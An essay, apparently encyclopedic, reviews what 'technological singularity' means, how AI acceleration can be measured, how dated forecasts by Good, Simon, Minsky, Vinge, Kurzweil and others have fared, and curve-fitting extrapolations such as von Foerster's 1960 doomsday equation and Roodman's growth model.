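# Predictions of the technological singularity and the evidence on whether AI progress is accelerating

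## What a technological singularity is, and what counts as acceleration

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines more intelligent than humans drive change so fast that earlier forecasts no longer hold. The statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism for it in 1965, and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized the term with a 1993 essay that expected the event within about thirty years. People have since argued over whether a singularity is possible, when it might happen, and whether the recent pace of artificial intelligence (AI) is an early sign of it. In much of this debate, people talk past each other because they use "singularity" for at least three different ideas and often speak of "acceleration" without saying what quantity is accelerating.

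### One word, three ideas

The oldest idea of a technological singularity is about ever faster change. In *John von Neumann*, a 1958 tribute to his late friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology. Ulam wrote that this acceleration seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula breaks down, as 1/x does at x = 0. Ulam was paraphrasing, so it is unknown how much of the wording was von Neumann's, and the sentence does not mention intelligent machines.

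In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge quotes the passage and remarks that von Neumann seems to have had normal progress in mind, whereas Vinge considers superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He describes the singularity as a point "where our models must be discarded", beyond which we can't predict what will happen. Vinge thought science-fiction writers had encountered this limit first, as their most careful extrapolations ran into the unknowable sooner and sooner.

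Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, had already offered a mechanism. A machine that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity would also surpass people at designing machines, so it could design a better machine than people can. That machine could then design a still better one, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later quotations often drop that condition. Researchers now usually speak of recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI improves its successor and each improvement helps produce the next.

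The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, split Good's argument into three premises: people will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human; AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after; and AI far more intelligent again will follow soon after that. All three assume that no disaster, ban or loss of interest gets in the way, and that the intelligence of different systems can be compared on a common measure. Chalmers uses "soon after" loosely, to mean "within decades".

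Good's reasoning makes it plausible that each machine can design a better one, but it does not follow that the improvements stay large. Suppose the first machine's successor gains 10 points on some scale of ability, the next gains 5, the next 2.5, and so on. Every machine is better than its designer, but the total gain never exceeds 20 points. An intelligence explosion requires the gains to stay large as the work gets harder, and whether they do is an empirical question.

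Yudkowsky (2007), an early writer on the risks of AI, sorted these three ideas into schools called accelerating change, event horizon and intelligence explosion. He argued that their modest versions support one another but their strong versions conflict. For example, a forecast that extends a smooth curve of computing power to 2099, straight through the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both the event horizon claim that the future after that arrival is unpredictable and the intelligence explosion claim that progress will jump to a new speed once machines do the research.

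Accelerating change does not require superhuman minds. Human researchers with better tools and more money could speed up medicine, energy and transport for a long time. A prediction horizon does not require a chain of machines designing machines, because superhuman intelligence could arise in other ways. Vinge's list included computer networks, links between brains and computers, and biology. A generation of biologically enhanced people might do things that nobody today could foresee, even if they never managed a second round of enhancement. An intelligence explosion could also happen within AI software while clinical trials and construction took as long as they do now, which would leave much of the near future quite predictable.

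The horizon may also be incomplete, hiding the details of the future but not its outline. In the strong version of the idea, as Yudkowsky stated it, predicting a superhuman mind requires being at least as smart, just as predicting the moves of the chess computer Deep Blue requires playing at its level. But a spectator who cannot guess a single move can still predict, with some confidence, who will win.

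Human-level AI and superintelligence differ from all three ideas because they are levels of ability, regardless of how fast AI reaches them. Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people. Definitions vary a lot, so a forecast means little unless it includes one. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks; Chalmers suggests a gap as wide as the one between the most intelligent human and a mouse. Human engineers might reach either level through slow, ordinary work, without an intelligence explosion. An explosion might also begin below human level, with a system that is excellent at AI research but very bad at other work, such as running a hospital ward.

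### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Judging whether AI is speeding up requires something to measure. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring an AI system's answers. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Reinforcement learning is a training method that has a model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. A reasoning model works through a problem in a long series of written steps before it answers, and developers train it to do this largely with reinforcement learning.

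One measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Length is measured by the time a human expert needs for the task. Under linear growth, the horizon increases by the same amount in every period, such as one hour every 7 months. Under exponential growth, it multiplies by the same factor in every period, so the doubling time is constant. Under hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

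Suppose the first doubling takes 6 months and each later one takes half as long as the last. The doublings then take 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months and so on, and any number of them takes less than 12 months in total. The formula for the horizon after t months is 12/(12 − t) hours, which has a mathematical singularity at t = 12, where it has no value.

| Months from now | Linear: one more hour every 7 months | Exponential: doubles every 7 months | Exponential: doubles every 3.5 months | Hyperbolic: each doubling takes half as long as the last |
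| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 1.9 hours | 1.8 hours | 3.3 hours | 2 hours |
| 9 | 2.3 hours | 2.4 hours | 5.9 hours | 4 hours |
| 11 | 2.6 hours | 3.0 hours | 8.8 hours | 12 hours |
| 12 | 2.7 hours | 3.3 hours | 10.8 hours | infinite |
| 24 | 4.4 hours | 10.8 hours | 116 hours | no value |

Over two years, a doubling time of 7 months gives about an 11-fold improvement, and a doubling time of 3.5 months gives about a 116-fold one. The early rows matter more for interpreting real data. At six months the linear curve, the slower exponential and the hyperbola are almost level, and at nine months the hyperbola is still below the faster exponential, so a few noisy data points could fit any of them. The research group Epoch AI had this problem when it fitted eight kinds of curve to AI progress. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports that several faster-than-linear curves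 fit well on each measure that had sped up, so the group could not determine a precise growth rate.

Hyperbolic growth would follow naturally if AI did its own research. Chalmers quotes Yudkowsky's 1996 argument that if computing speed doubles for every two years of work by the designers, and the designers are themselves computers, then the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and so on, so that speed becomes infinite after four years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and notes that it is logically independent of Good's intelligence explosion, since machines could get faster without getting more intelligent, or the reverse. Physics rules out infinite growth in either case. Even if a hyperbola fits past data well, growth must depart from it before the date at which it diverges, and the formula doesn't show what will cause the change.

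### Why the answer depends on the scale

With a steady 7-month doubling time, the system gains one hour in the first 7 months, two in the next 7, and four in the 7 after that. Progress measured in hours is therefore accelerating, but on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, the same record is a straight line and shows no acceleration. Both descriptions are correct, so whether progress is accelerating depends on the scale used.

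Analysts usually measure time horizons on a logarithmic scale, where acceleration means a shorter doubling time. Epoch AI does this because the trend is then roughly straight. The convention is sensible, but "no acceleration" on that scale is compatible with enormous change. At a steady 7-month doubling time, a one-hour horizon grows to a full month of working hours in a little over four years. A linear scale misleads in the other direction. The essay *General capability* points out that if a quantity doubles every six months, the last seven months have always added more than all previous history.

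Most benchmark scores are worse measures of progress, because their units have no particular meaning. In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka (2026) uses the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A new model that scores 20 percentage points above the last one has solved 60 more problems. A better training method may have sped up progress in mathematics generally, or the 60 problems may have been much alike and all required one skill that the last model lacked. The score is the same either way, so it is decent evidence about which model is better but poor evidence about how much better.

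Combining many benchmarks helps only in part. Epoch AI publishes a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which places models' ability and benchmarks' difficulty on one scale. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as its ability overtakes the difficulty, and the spacing between models depends on assumptions like that one. The method put the step from OpenAI's GPT-4 to GPT-5 at possibly twice the size of the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had found the later step less impressive. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests thin data on the older models as one reason for this result. *General capability* is more critical and argues that the spacing is largely an artefact of the modelling.

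Lizka is more comfortable with time horizons, since an hour of expert work is at least a real quantity. But even a steepening time-horizon curve may not indicate an intelligence explosion. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd reports a common expectation that horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should manage several months too. If so, the measured horizon could shoot upward when a model acquires a fairly ordinary skill.

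In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) define AI progress as accelerating when each advance of a given size, such as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, takes less time than the last. Someone must still judge which advances are the same size. Under this definition, an intelligence explosion is possible without acceleration if AI takes over the research and progress jumps to a much higher speed, then stays at that speed. Past advances of this kind have each needed an exponential increase in computing power, data and human effort, so even steady progress has depended on fast-growing inputs.

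### A higher rate, higher inputs and AI as the cause

Even if researchers agree on a scale and the rate of progress has clearly risen, they still need to determine whether more money and chips explain the rise and, separately, whether AI itself caused it.

The curve alone doesn't show why progress sped up, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Suppose a company multiplies its training compute by 4 every year, and better algorithms contribute another factor of 4. Effective compute then grows 16-fold a year, or four doublings. If the company buys more chips so that training compute grows 16-fold a year instead, effective compute grows 64-fold a year, or six doublings. If ability rises by a fixed amount with each doubling,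 progress is now 50% faster, even though AI has done none of the research. The scores would be the same if training compute had kept growing 4-fold a year while algorithms improved 16-fold a year.

Even if an acceleration did not come from more chips, AI did not necessarily cause it, because better algorithms can come from more researchers or from one good human idea. Epoch AI found that three of its four measures had sped up, and that the change coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. A new training method can speed up progress like this without AI helping to improve AI. The categories also overlap. If a company spends its revenue from AI on chips, AI has helped to speed up its own development without doing any research.

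METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed the rate of progress separately from its cause when it studied the AI company Anthropic in 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Its guess that AI accounted for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, was less certain, and it thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed to the speed-up of late 2025.

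Evidence that AI helps researchers does not by itself show how much faster AI is progressing. Researcher uplift is how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR from which some colleagues dissented, examined Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Because coding is only part of the job, this does not mean they were doing eight times as much research, and Kwa estimated an uplift of more than two. Even an uplift of two would not double the pace of AI progress if some of the time is spent waiting for training runs to finish. Suppose a new model takes 12 months, half of it researchers' work and half of it waiting. Doubling the researchers' speed would cut the total to 9 months, making progress a third faster.

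## Dated forecasts of a singularity and how they turned out

Forecasts of superhuman machines go back at least to 1959. Most of those that people still quote have lost a detail, such as a condition, a range of years or the forecaster's definition, and whether the forecast was right often depends on that detail. The forecasts from before 1971 that named a date have all failed. Most of the later ones are still unresolved, including the version of Vinge's 1993 forecast that he stood by for the rest of his life.

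### Vinge's thirty years

Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* contains three versions of his forecast. The abstract says that people will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", and that the human era will end shortly after. The body of the essay predicts that superhuman intelligence will actually be created within those thirty years. The science-fiction writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the previous thirty years. Vinge therefore also gave specific years: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

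Vinge's forecast of superhuman intelligence within thirty years failed. He presented the essay in March 1993, so the period ended in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 did better than most people on many written exams, but it could not reliably finish work that takes an expert an hour, and nobody seriously considered it superhuman in general.

The version of Vinge's forecast in the abstract is too vague to score. If someone builds a superhuman AI in 2028 by scaling up the methods of 2023, a defender could argue that the means existed in 2023 and only the money was missing.

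Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 is a better forecast. The first half has come true, since nothing superhuman appeared before 2005, although several of the best-known earlier forecasts had put the event well before then. The second half stays open until the end of 2030. Vinge gave no probability, and "surprised" could mean that he gave later dates a 5% chance or a 25% chance. He also remarked that he would sometimes be more comfortable viewing these events from a thousand years away instead of twenty, which suggests that he was thinking of a date nearer 2013 than 2030.

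Vinge based his forecast mostly on hardware. Computers had improved along a steady curve for decades, and he extended it to the point where they would match the brain, using an estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec. The date depended on how much computing a brain does, and experts disagreed widely about that. At a 1992 workshop that Vinge describes, most participants agreed with Moravec that parity was 10 to 40 years off. Some thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assumed, which could leave a ten-billionfold gap. If computing power doubles every 18 months, then counting from 1992, a thousandfold gap closes in about 15 years, around 2007, and a ten-billionfold gap in about 50 years, around 2042.

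Vinge also thought that hardware would not be enough. He expected developing the software to be "a tricky process, involving lots of false starts and experimentation", so self-aware machines would arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains. This is the weakest part of the forecast, because the date combines a hardware estimate with a software delay whose length he never estimated.

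The expectation itself has held up well, though. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, noted that the largest computers had reached petaflops (a million billion operations a second) and that hardware still seemed on track with Moravec's projection. Software that could hold a sensible conversation on almost any subject came about a decade later.

### What Vinge said about the date afterwards

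Vinge never changed his predicted date range. In a 1997 interview quoted in More's *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said that his estimates had not changed and that he considered the singularity one of the more plausible scenarios, not a certainty. In notes he added to the essay in 2003, reprinted in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he still thought the range reasonable.

In *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview*, McCauley (2009) asked Vinge whether his forecast was on track, roughly halfway through the period it covered. Vinge said it was, provided that no catastrophe such as nuclear war intervened. He added that pure AI had been "in eclipse" and that the supercomputers of the next decade might bring some surprises. Three years later, a neural network running on two graphics cards rather than a supercomputer won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and started the present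 era of AI.

He seems to have last commented on the date in Think:Act Magazine's *Should we fear AI and singularity?* (2018). He said that if superhuman intelligence is possible, he would be surprised if it had not arrived by 2030, and only a civilization-ending catastrophe could prevent or postpone it. He died in March 2024, almost seven years before the window closed.

The exclusion of catastrophes has made no difference so far, because no catastrophe of that size has occurred. The condition "if such a development is possible" matters more, because anyone who includes it can conclude, if 2030 passes without the development, that it was never possible. The original sentence has the same gap if read very literally, because an event that never happens does not happen after 2030. But Vinge had just written that he believed superhuman intelligence would be created within thirty years, so if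 it does not exist by January 2031, it will be fair to conclude that he was wrong.

### The signs Vinge told readers to watch for

Vinge was unusual among forecasters of his time in describing what people should see as the singularity approached and what they should see if it was not coming.

In 1993, Vernor Vinge predicted that automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs, leaving productive work to "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity" and causing widespread technological unemployment. His prediction about higher-level jobs looks good. AI now does a large part of the work in programming, translation, illustration and legal drafting, which all require training, while plumbing and nursing have changed much less. The rest of his forecast has not come true. Some white-collar occupations are shrinking, but most people in rich countries who want work still have it.

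Vinge also expected ideas to spread ever faster. He recalled that when he began writing, a new idea took decades to reach the general culture, and that by 1993 it took about eighteen months. He conceded that he might be losing his imagination with age. In 2009 he told McCauley that the ideas in his novel *Rainbows End* were going from crazy to blasé painfully fast. This is poor evidence for or against a coming singularity, because nobody has a good measure of how fast ideas spread, and the internet would have sped them up whether or not superhuman machines were on the way. The same goes for his report that comic-book writers worried about how to impress readers once ordinary technology could produce any spectacle.

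Vinge has mostly been wrong so far about the route to superhuman ability. He thought amplifying human intelligence, through networks and closer links between people and computers, would very likely be much easier than building pure AI. Brain implants remain a medical technology for a small number of patients, while AI has advanced much faster. But he counted a PhD with a good workstation as amplified intelligence, so a mathematician working with an AI model is an example of both routes.

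Vinge's signs of failure are more informative because he tied them to mechanisms. In 1993 he imagined hardware performance levelling off in the early 2000s because chips had become too complex for people to automate their design. Processor clock speeds, which had risen for decades, did stall in the mid-2000s, but the cause was heat, and chipmakers got around it by using many processors in parallel.

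Vinge (2005) partly anticipated this in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, suggesting that even if some hardware stopped improving, large, simple structures such as memory would probably keep improving. A graphics chip is largely one simple unit repeated thousands of times, which is the kind of hardware neural networks turned out to need.

By 2003 Vinge thought he had missed the strongest argument against a singularity, that people might build computers with enough raw power but never learn to organize the parts. He offered a half-joking law for that scenario, in which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware. Every tenfold increase in computing power would then bring the same improvement. Past progress in AI, with its fast-growing inputs, looks a bit like this. But if hardware keeps growing exponentially, a logarithmic law still allows steady progress, though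 each step takes far more hardware than the last. So Vinge's law could be roughly true without producing the bleak future he associated with it.

*What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) describes how the singularity might fail to arrive. Large software projects fail so badly that no amount of money can disguise it. Buyers then lose interest in faster chips that nobody can use, manufacturers slow down, and hardware stagnates even though physics would have allowed further progress. Vinge called the result the "Age of Failed Dreams" and pictured ageing enthusiasts in 2040 asking where the singularity was.

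Nearly the opposite has happened, because developers found software that improves with more chips, and they now want more chips than manufacturers can make. Vinge's 2003 notes named progress in applying biological ideas to massively parallel systems as one of two trends to watch, and a neural network trained on thousands of chips fits that description closely.

This rules out one way the singularity could fail to happen. It is weaker evidence that a singularity is coming, because we would also see growing hardware and very useful software if AI stayed a powerful tool for a long time.

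### Good, Simon and Minsky

Good's most famous forecast, from the 1965 paper that introduced the intelligence explosion, was that it was "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century. One miss cannot refute a claim that something is more likely than not, but Good forecast the event at least four times, and all the dates have passed. Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original forecasts in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half (1972 to 1989), provided that people managed it within a century at all. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and by 1970 his guess was about 1994, give or take ten years.

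Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, based the 1978 date on an argument about evolution rather than an extrapolation. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but human forms took up only about a million of those years. Good therefore reasoned that the hard part must be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Getting from the lizard to a baby would cost many times more money, and getting from an ordinary baby to a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

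Good estimated the cost at between $50 million and $5 billion, based on the number of neurons in the human cortex. He did not explain how he chose the year, a guess he introduced with the words "for what it is worth".

Good also wrote that if his forecast failed, people might have to settle for machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for retrieving information. Such machines would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but most of the results would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people. This describes the chatbots of 2023 very well.

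The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", the line that critics of AI quote most often. Writers usually date the prediction to a 1965 book, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960, so the deadline was either 1980 or 1985, and machines could not do all human work by either date.

Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the next sentence Simon said that people would keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. I think this defence gives Simon too much credit.

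Comparative advantage concerns relative cost, and people can keep it even where machines do every job better, just as a surgeon who types faster than any secretary still gains by hiring one. It therefore doesn't change Simon's claim about what machines would be technically able to do. Simon was also too optimistic on the narrower question of chess. In 1957 he predicted that a computer would win the world championship within ten years, but IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997.

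Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. The forecast missed by so much that the vagueness of "few" doesn't matter. In 1997 computers could play superb chess but could not understand a children's story. Minsky had earlier said that machines "may" surpass people within our lifetime, but the word "may" makes that claim impossible to prove wrong.

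A third forecast attributed to Minsky probably should not count against him. In *Life* magazine, Darrach (1970) quoted him as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, one that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser gives several reasons to distrust the article. A researcher who had spent time with Darrach said Darrach described robot demonstrations he had never seen, and the article called Alan Turing "Ronald".

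### Kurzweil, Legg and the dates still to come

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected computers to pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that a judge conversing by text could not tell the machine from a person. He treats passing the test as the mark of human-level AI. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he set the singularity for 2045, based largely on a calculation about computing power. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

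The 2029 forecast has an unusually clear test, because Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor on it in 2002. Under their rules, three judges each interview the machine and three human competitors for two hours apiece. Machines have already passed easier versions. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges who chatted with GPT-4.5 and a real person for five minutes picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. Two hours with a suspicious expert is a much harder test. Passing it would win Kurzweil the bet but would not show that the machine could do nearly all intellectual work, so the forecast could be right under one definition and wrong under the other.

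The 2045 date is harder to score. Kurzweil wrote that the machine intelligence created in that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today, but there is no agreed unit for measuring this. The 16-year gap between his 2029 and 2045 dates is also odd, because Good and Vinge expected the runaway to begin soon after machines overtook people. If they were right about the mechanism and Kurzweil is right about 2029, then 2045 is much too late.

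In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, put the chance of human-level AI at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming nothing like a nuclear war intervened. In 2023 he still gave even odds by 2028. A single outcome can't prove a 50% forecast right or wrong, so Legg will not have failed if 2029 begins without human-level AI. But his probabilities are more specific than Vinge's "surprised", and anyone can compare them with those of other forecasters.

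The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, gave reasons to expect superhuman AI within the first third of this century, so the forecast runs until about 2033.

| Forecast | Event | Deadline | Standing in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good, 1959 | Really useful artificial brain | 1972–1989 | Failed |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines able to do any human work | 1980 | Failed |
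| Minsky, 1961 | Machines "may" surpass people | "Our lifetime" | Too vague |
| Good, 1962 | Explosive progress in science | 1978 | Failed |
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | End of 2000 | Failed |
| Minsky, 1967 | Few intellectual abilities beyond machines | About 1992–1997 | Failed |
| Good, 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | Failed |
| Vinge, 1993 (abstract) | Means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | Too vague |
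| Vinge, 1993 (text) | Superhuman intelligence | 2023 | Failed |
| Vinge, 1993 (window) | Superhuman intelligence | 2005–2030 | Open |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Superhuman AI | About 2033 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Singularity | 2045 | Open, with no clear test |
| Legg, 2011 | Human-level AI, at even odds | 2028 | Open |

### Claims that the singularity has begun

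Some heads of AI companies say the singularity has already begun. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote in January 2026 that "we have entered the Singularity". If they are right, the singularity began within Vinge's forecast window, years before it closed. Both men have seen systems that the public has not, but they also raise money on the promise of such systems.

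Altman's essay is the more useful of the two because it contains an argument. He conceded that robots were not yet walking the streets and that people still died of disease, but argued that a singularity looks gradual to people living through it because each new wonder becomes routine. He also said that AI was already helping researchers build better AI. He called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", while granting that it is different from a system rewriting its own code unaided.

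Good's definition is the most demanding, because it requires a machine to surpass people at every intellectual activity. The AI systems of 2026 do not meet it. They know more than any individual, write working programs in minutes, and have solved mathematical problems that had defeated human experts, but they are still worse than competent people at running a long project without supervision and at noticing when their own work has gone wrong.

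That may be too strict, because an AI that was bad at many other things could still start an intelligence explosion. Altman has a better case on this point than he had in 2025, since METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, largely because of AI. But one would expect a doubling from very good tools as well as from the start of an intelligence explosion, and people still direct the research at these companies.

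Vinge's definition also requires that forecasts stop working. Altman predicted in his essay that 2026 would probably bring systems able to reach novel insights, and it did. This counts against his claim, because someone beyond Vinge's horizon should not be able to forecast the next year that well. Altman may have meant something else by "event horizon", which in physics is a boundary that nothing can recross and that a traveller might pass without noticing. In that case he was claiming that nobody can now stop AI development, which could be true without a singularity and false early in one.

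The looser idea of accelerating change fits 2026 well, but it also fitted 1958, when Ulam recalled von Neumann's remark, so it cannot be used to date the start of a singularity. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, allowed for a "soft takeoff" that lasts years and whose exact beginning and end are open to debate. If this is one, historians might eventually date its start to 2025, and an ordinary-looking December 2026 does not refute Altman or Musk, though it does mean that they announced the result early. Their claim would be much stronger if AI research kept speeding up at a company whose human researchers had stopped contributing.

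## Extrapolations from long-run growth and from computing power

Vinge and Kurzweil got their dates by extending curves, and other people have done the same with more data. Some fit a formula to the history of world population or economic output and find the year when the formula goes to infinity. Others estimate how much computing a human brain does, then work out when a machine of that power will be affordable. Several of these dates have now arrived, including one of the oldest, Friday 13 November 2026.

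### The 1960 doomsday equation

That date comes from a paper in *Science* by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. Biologists often assume that a population, such as fruit flies in a milk bottle, grows more slowly as it gets crowded. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people were different because they communicate. In their view, a larger population can cooperate more and copy more inventions, which improves living conditions and makes the population grow faster still.

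They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The result, with N as the number of people and t as the year, was:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Because the exponent is almost 1, the formula is nearly a constant divided by the number of years left. In 1960 there were 66.87 years left. Raising that to the power 0.99 gives about 64, and 179 billion divided by 64 is 2.8 billion people. The population then doubles each time half the remaining years have passed, until the denominator reaches zero on 13 November 2026, von Foerster's birthday. People who repeat the date usually leave out the fit's margin of error, which was five and a half years either way.

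| Year | Formula (billions) | United Nations estimate (billions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 |

The world population stayed above the formula's prediction for more than thirty years. Umpleby's 1987 update in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that the population was still ahead in 1994, about halfway to doomsday. It fell below the prediction almost immediately afterwards.

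Population growth fell below the formula's rate in the mid-1970s, but the population was by then so far above the formula's prediction that it took another twenty years to fall below it. The formula requires annual growth of 0.99 divided by the years left, which is 1.5% in 1960, 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and had dropped to about 1% by 2020.

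The cause was falling birth rates, from about five children per woman in the early 1960s to about 2.2 now. The formula relied on a loop in which more people produce more ideas, more ideas produce more output, and more output supports more people. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* dates the break in this loop to about 1880, when people began to have fewer children as output rose. World population growth kept accelerating for decades after that, largely because death rates fell in poorer countries. Von Foerster and his colleagues had hoped for lower birth rates. They proposed a "peoplo-stat" to hold births level with deaths and calculated that it would have to halve the birth rate. The birth rate has since halved, mostly without deliberate control.

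They also tested how stable their date was. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, each using the data of the time. These margins are measured against the 1960 forecast, since there was no actual doomsday to compare with, so they show that the population had followed the same curve for a long time. The formula fails badly for the distant past, because it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

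The data also support 2026 less firmly than the small margin suggests. *End of the world in 2026?*, a page with an interactive version of the formula, points out that an exponent of 1.17 and a doomsday around 2100 also fit reasonably well.

### The same curve for economic output

Economic output is a better candidate for this kind of formula than population, because it can keep growing when families get smaller. Its growth over thousands of years also looks hyperbolic. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* estimates that each doubling of the world economy has multiplied its yearly increase by about 2.8 to 3.4, whereas exponential growth would have doubled it. If the pattern continued, growth would become infinite about 200 years after it reached 1% a year.

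Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, built a more careful version for the funder Open Philanthropy, which is now called Coefficient Giving. In his model, the growth rate of output y is roughly

s·y^B + δ + ε

The first term is the feedback from the size of the economy, δ is a constant that covers depreciation, and ε is a random shock. The shocks let the model produce many alternative histories, including ones in which an epidemic delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. If B is above zero, the feedback term becomes infinite at a finite date, unless depreciation or negative shocks outweigh it first.

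| Data | Median year of "explosion" |
| --- | --- |
| Output since 1 million BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| The same, with one figure per decade after 1950 | 2041 |
| Output since 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 2047 |
| The preferred series, ending in 2000 | 2031 |
| The same years, with another economist's output estimates | 2022 |
| Population instead of output, since 10,000 BCE | 2175 |

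When Roodman added the data for 2000 to 2019, the date in the preferred version moved from 2031 to 2047. The explosion was only three years closer in 2019 than it had been in 2000, because growth had been too slow for the curve. Ignoring random shocks, an explosion 28 years away with B at 0.55 requires growth of about 6.5% a year, but output only doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year. Roodman found that growth since 1960 has fallen further and further below the model's predictions.

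The model also gives a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁹ that output never explodes. This probability holds only if the equation is right, and Roodman doesn't believe output will become infinite. He notes that the model leaves out the limited energy available on Earth. When he added to the model natural resources that economic activity uses up, output rose steeply and then collapsed to zero. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that it could either grow enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or crash.

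His best argument is that people shouldn't treat steady growth as normal. Standard economic models produce it only because economists assume that some input, such as population or technology, grows at a steady rate. If everything in the model depends on everything else, growth almost always speeds up or collapses. So although American output per person has grown at about 1.7% a year since 1820, economists have no simple theory of why it should continue to do so. This is a fair reason to take acceleration seriously, but not a basis for predicting a date.

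AI could restart the feedback loop that falling birth rates broke. Coefficient Giving describes a version in which more ideas lead to more output, more output pays for more AI systems, and these produce more ideas. The timing would then depend on when AI can replace human researchers and workers, which can't be estimated from data on Roman or medieval output. A curve fitted to past growth may therefore support the claim that such an economy would grow explosively, but it gives almost no evidence about whether that economy will arrive in 2030 or 2090.

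### Poor data and sudden jumps

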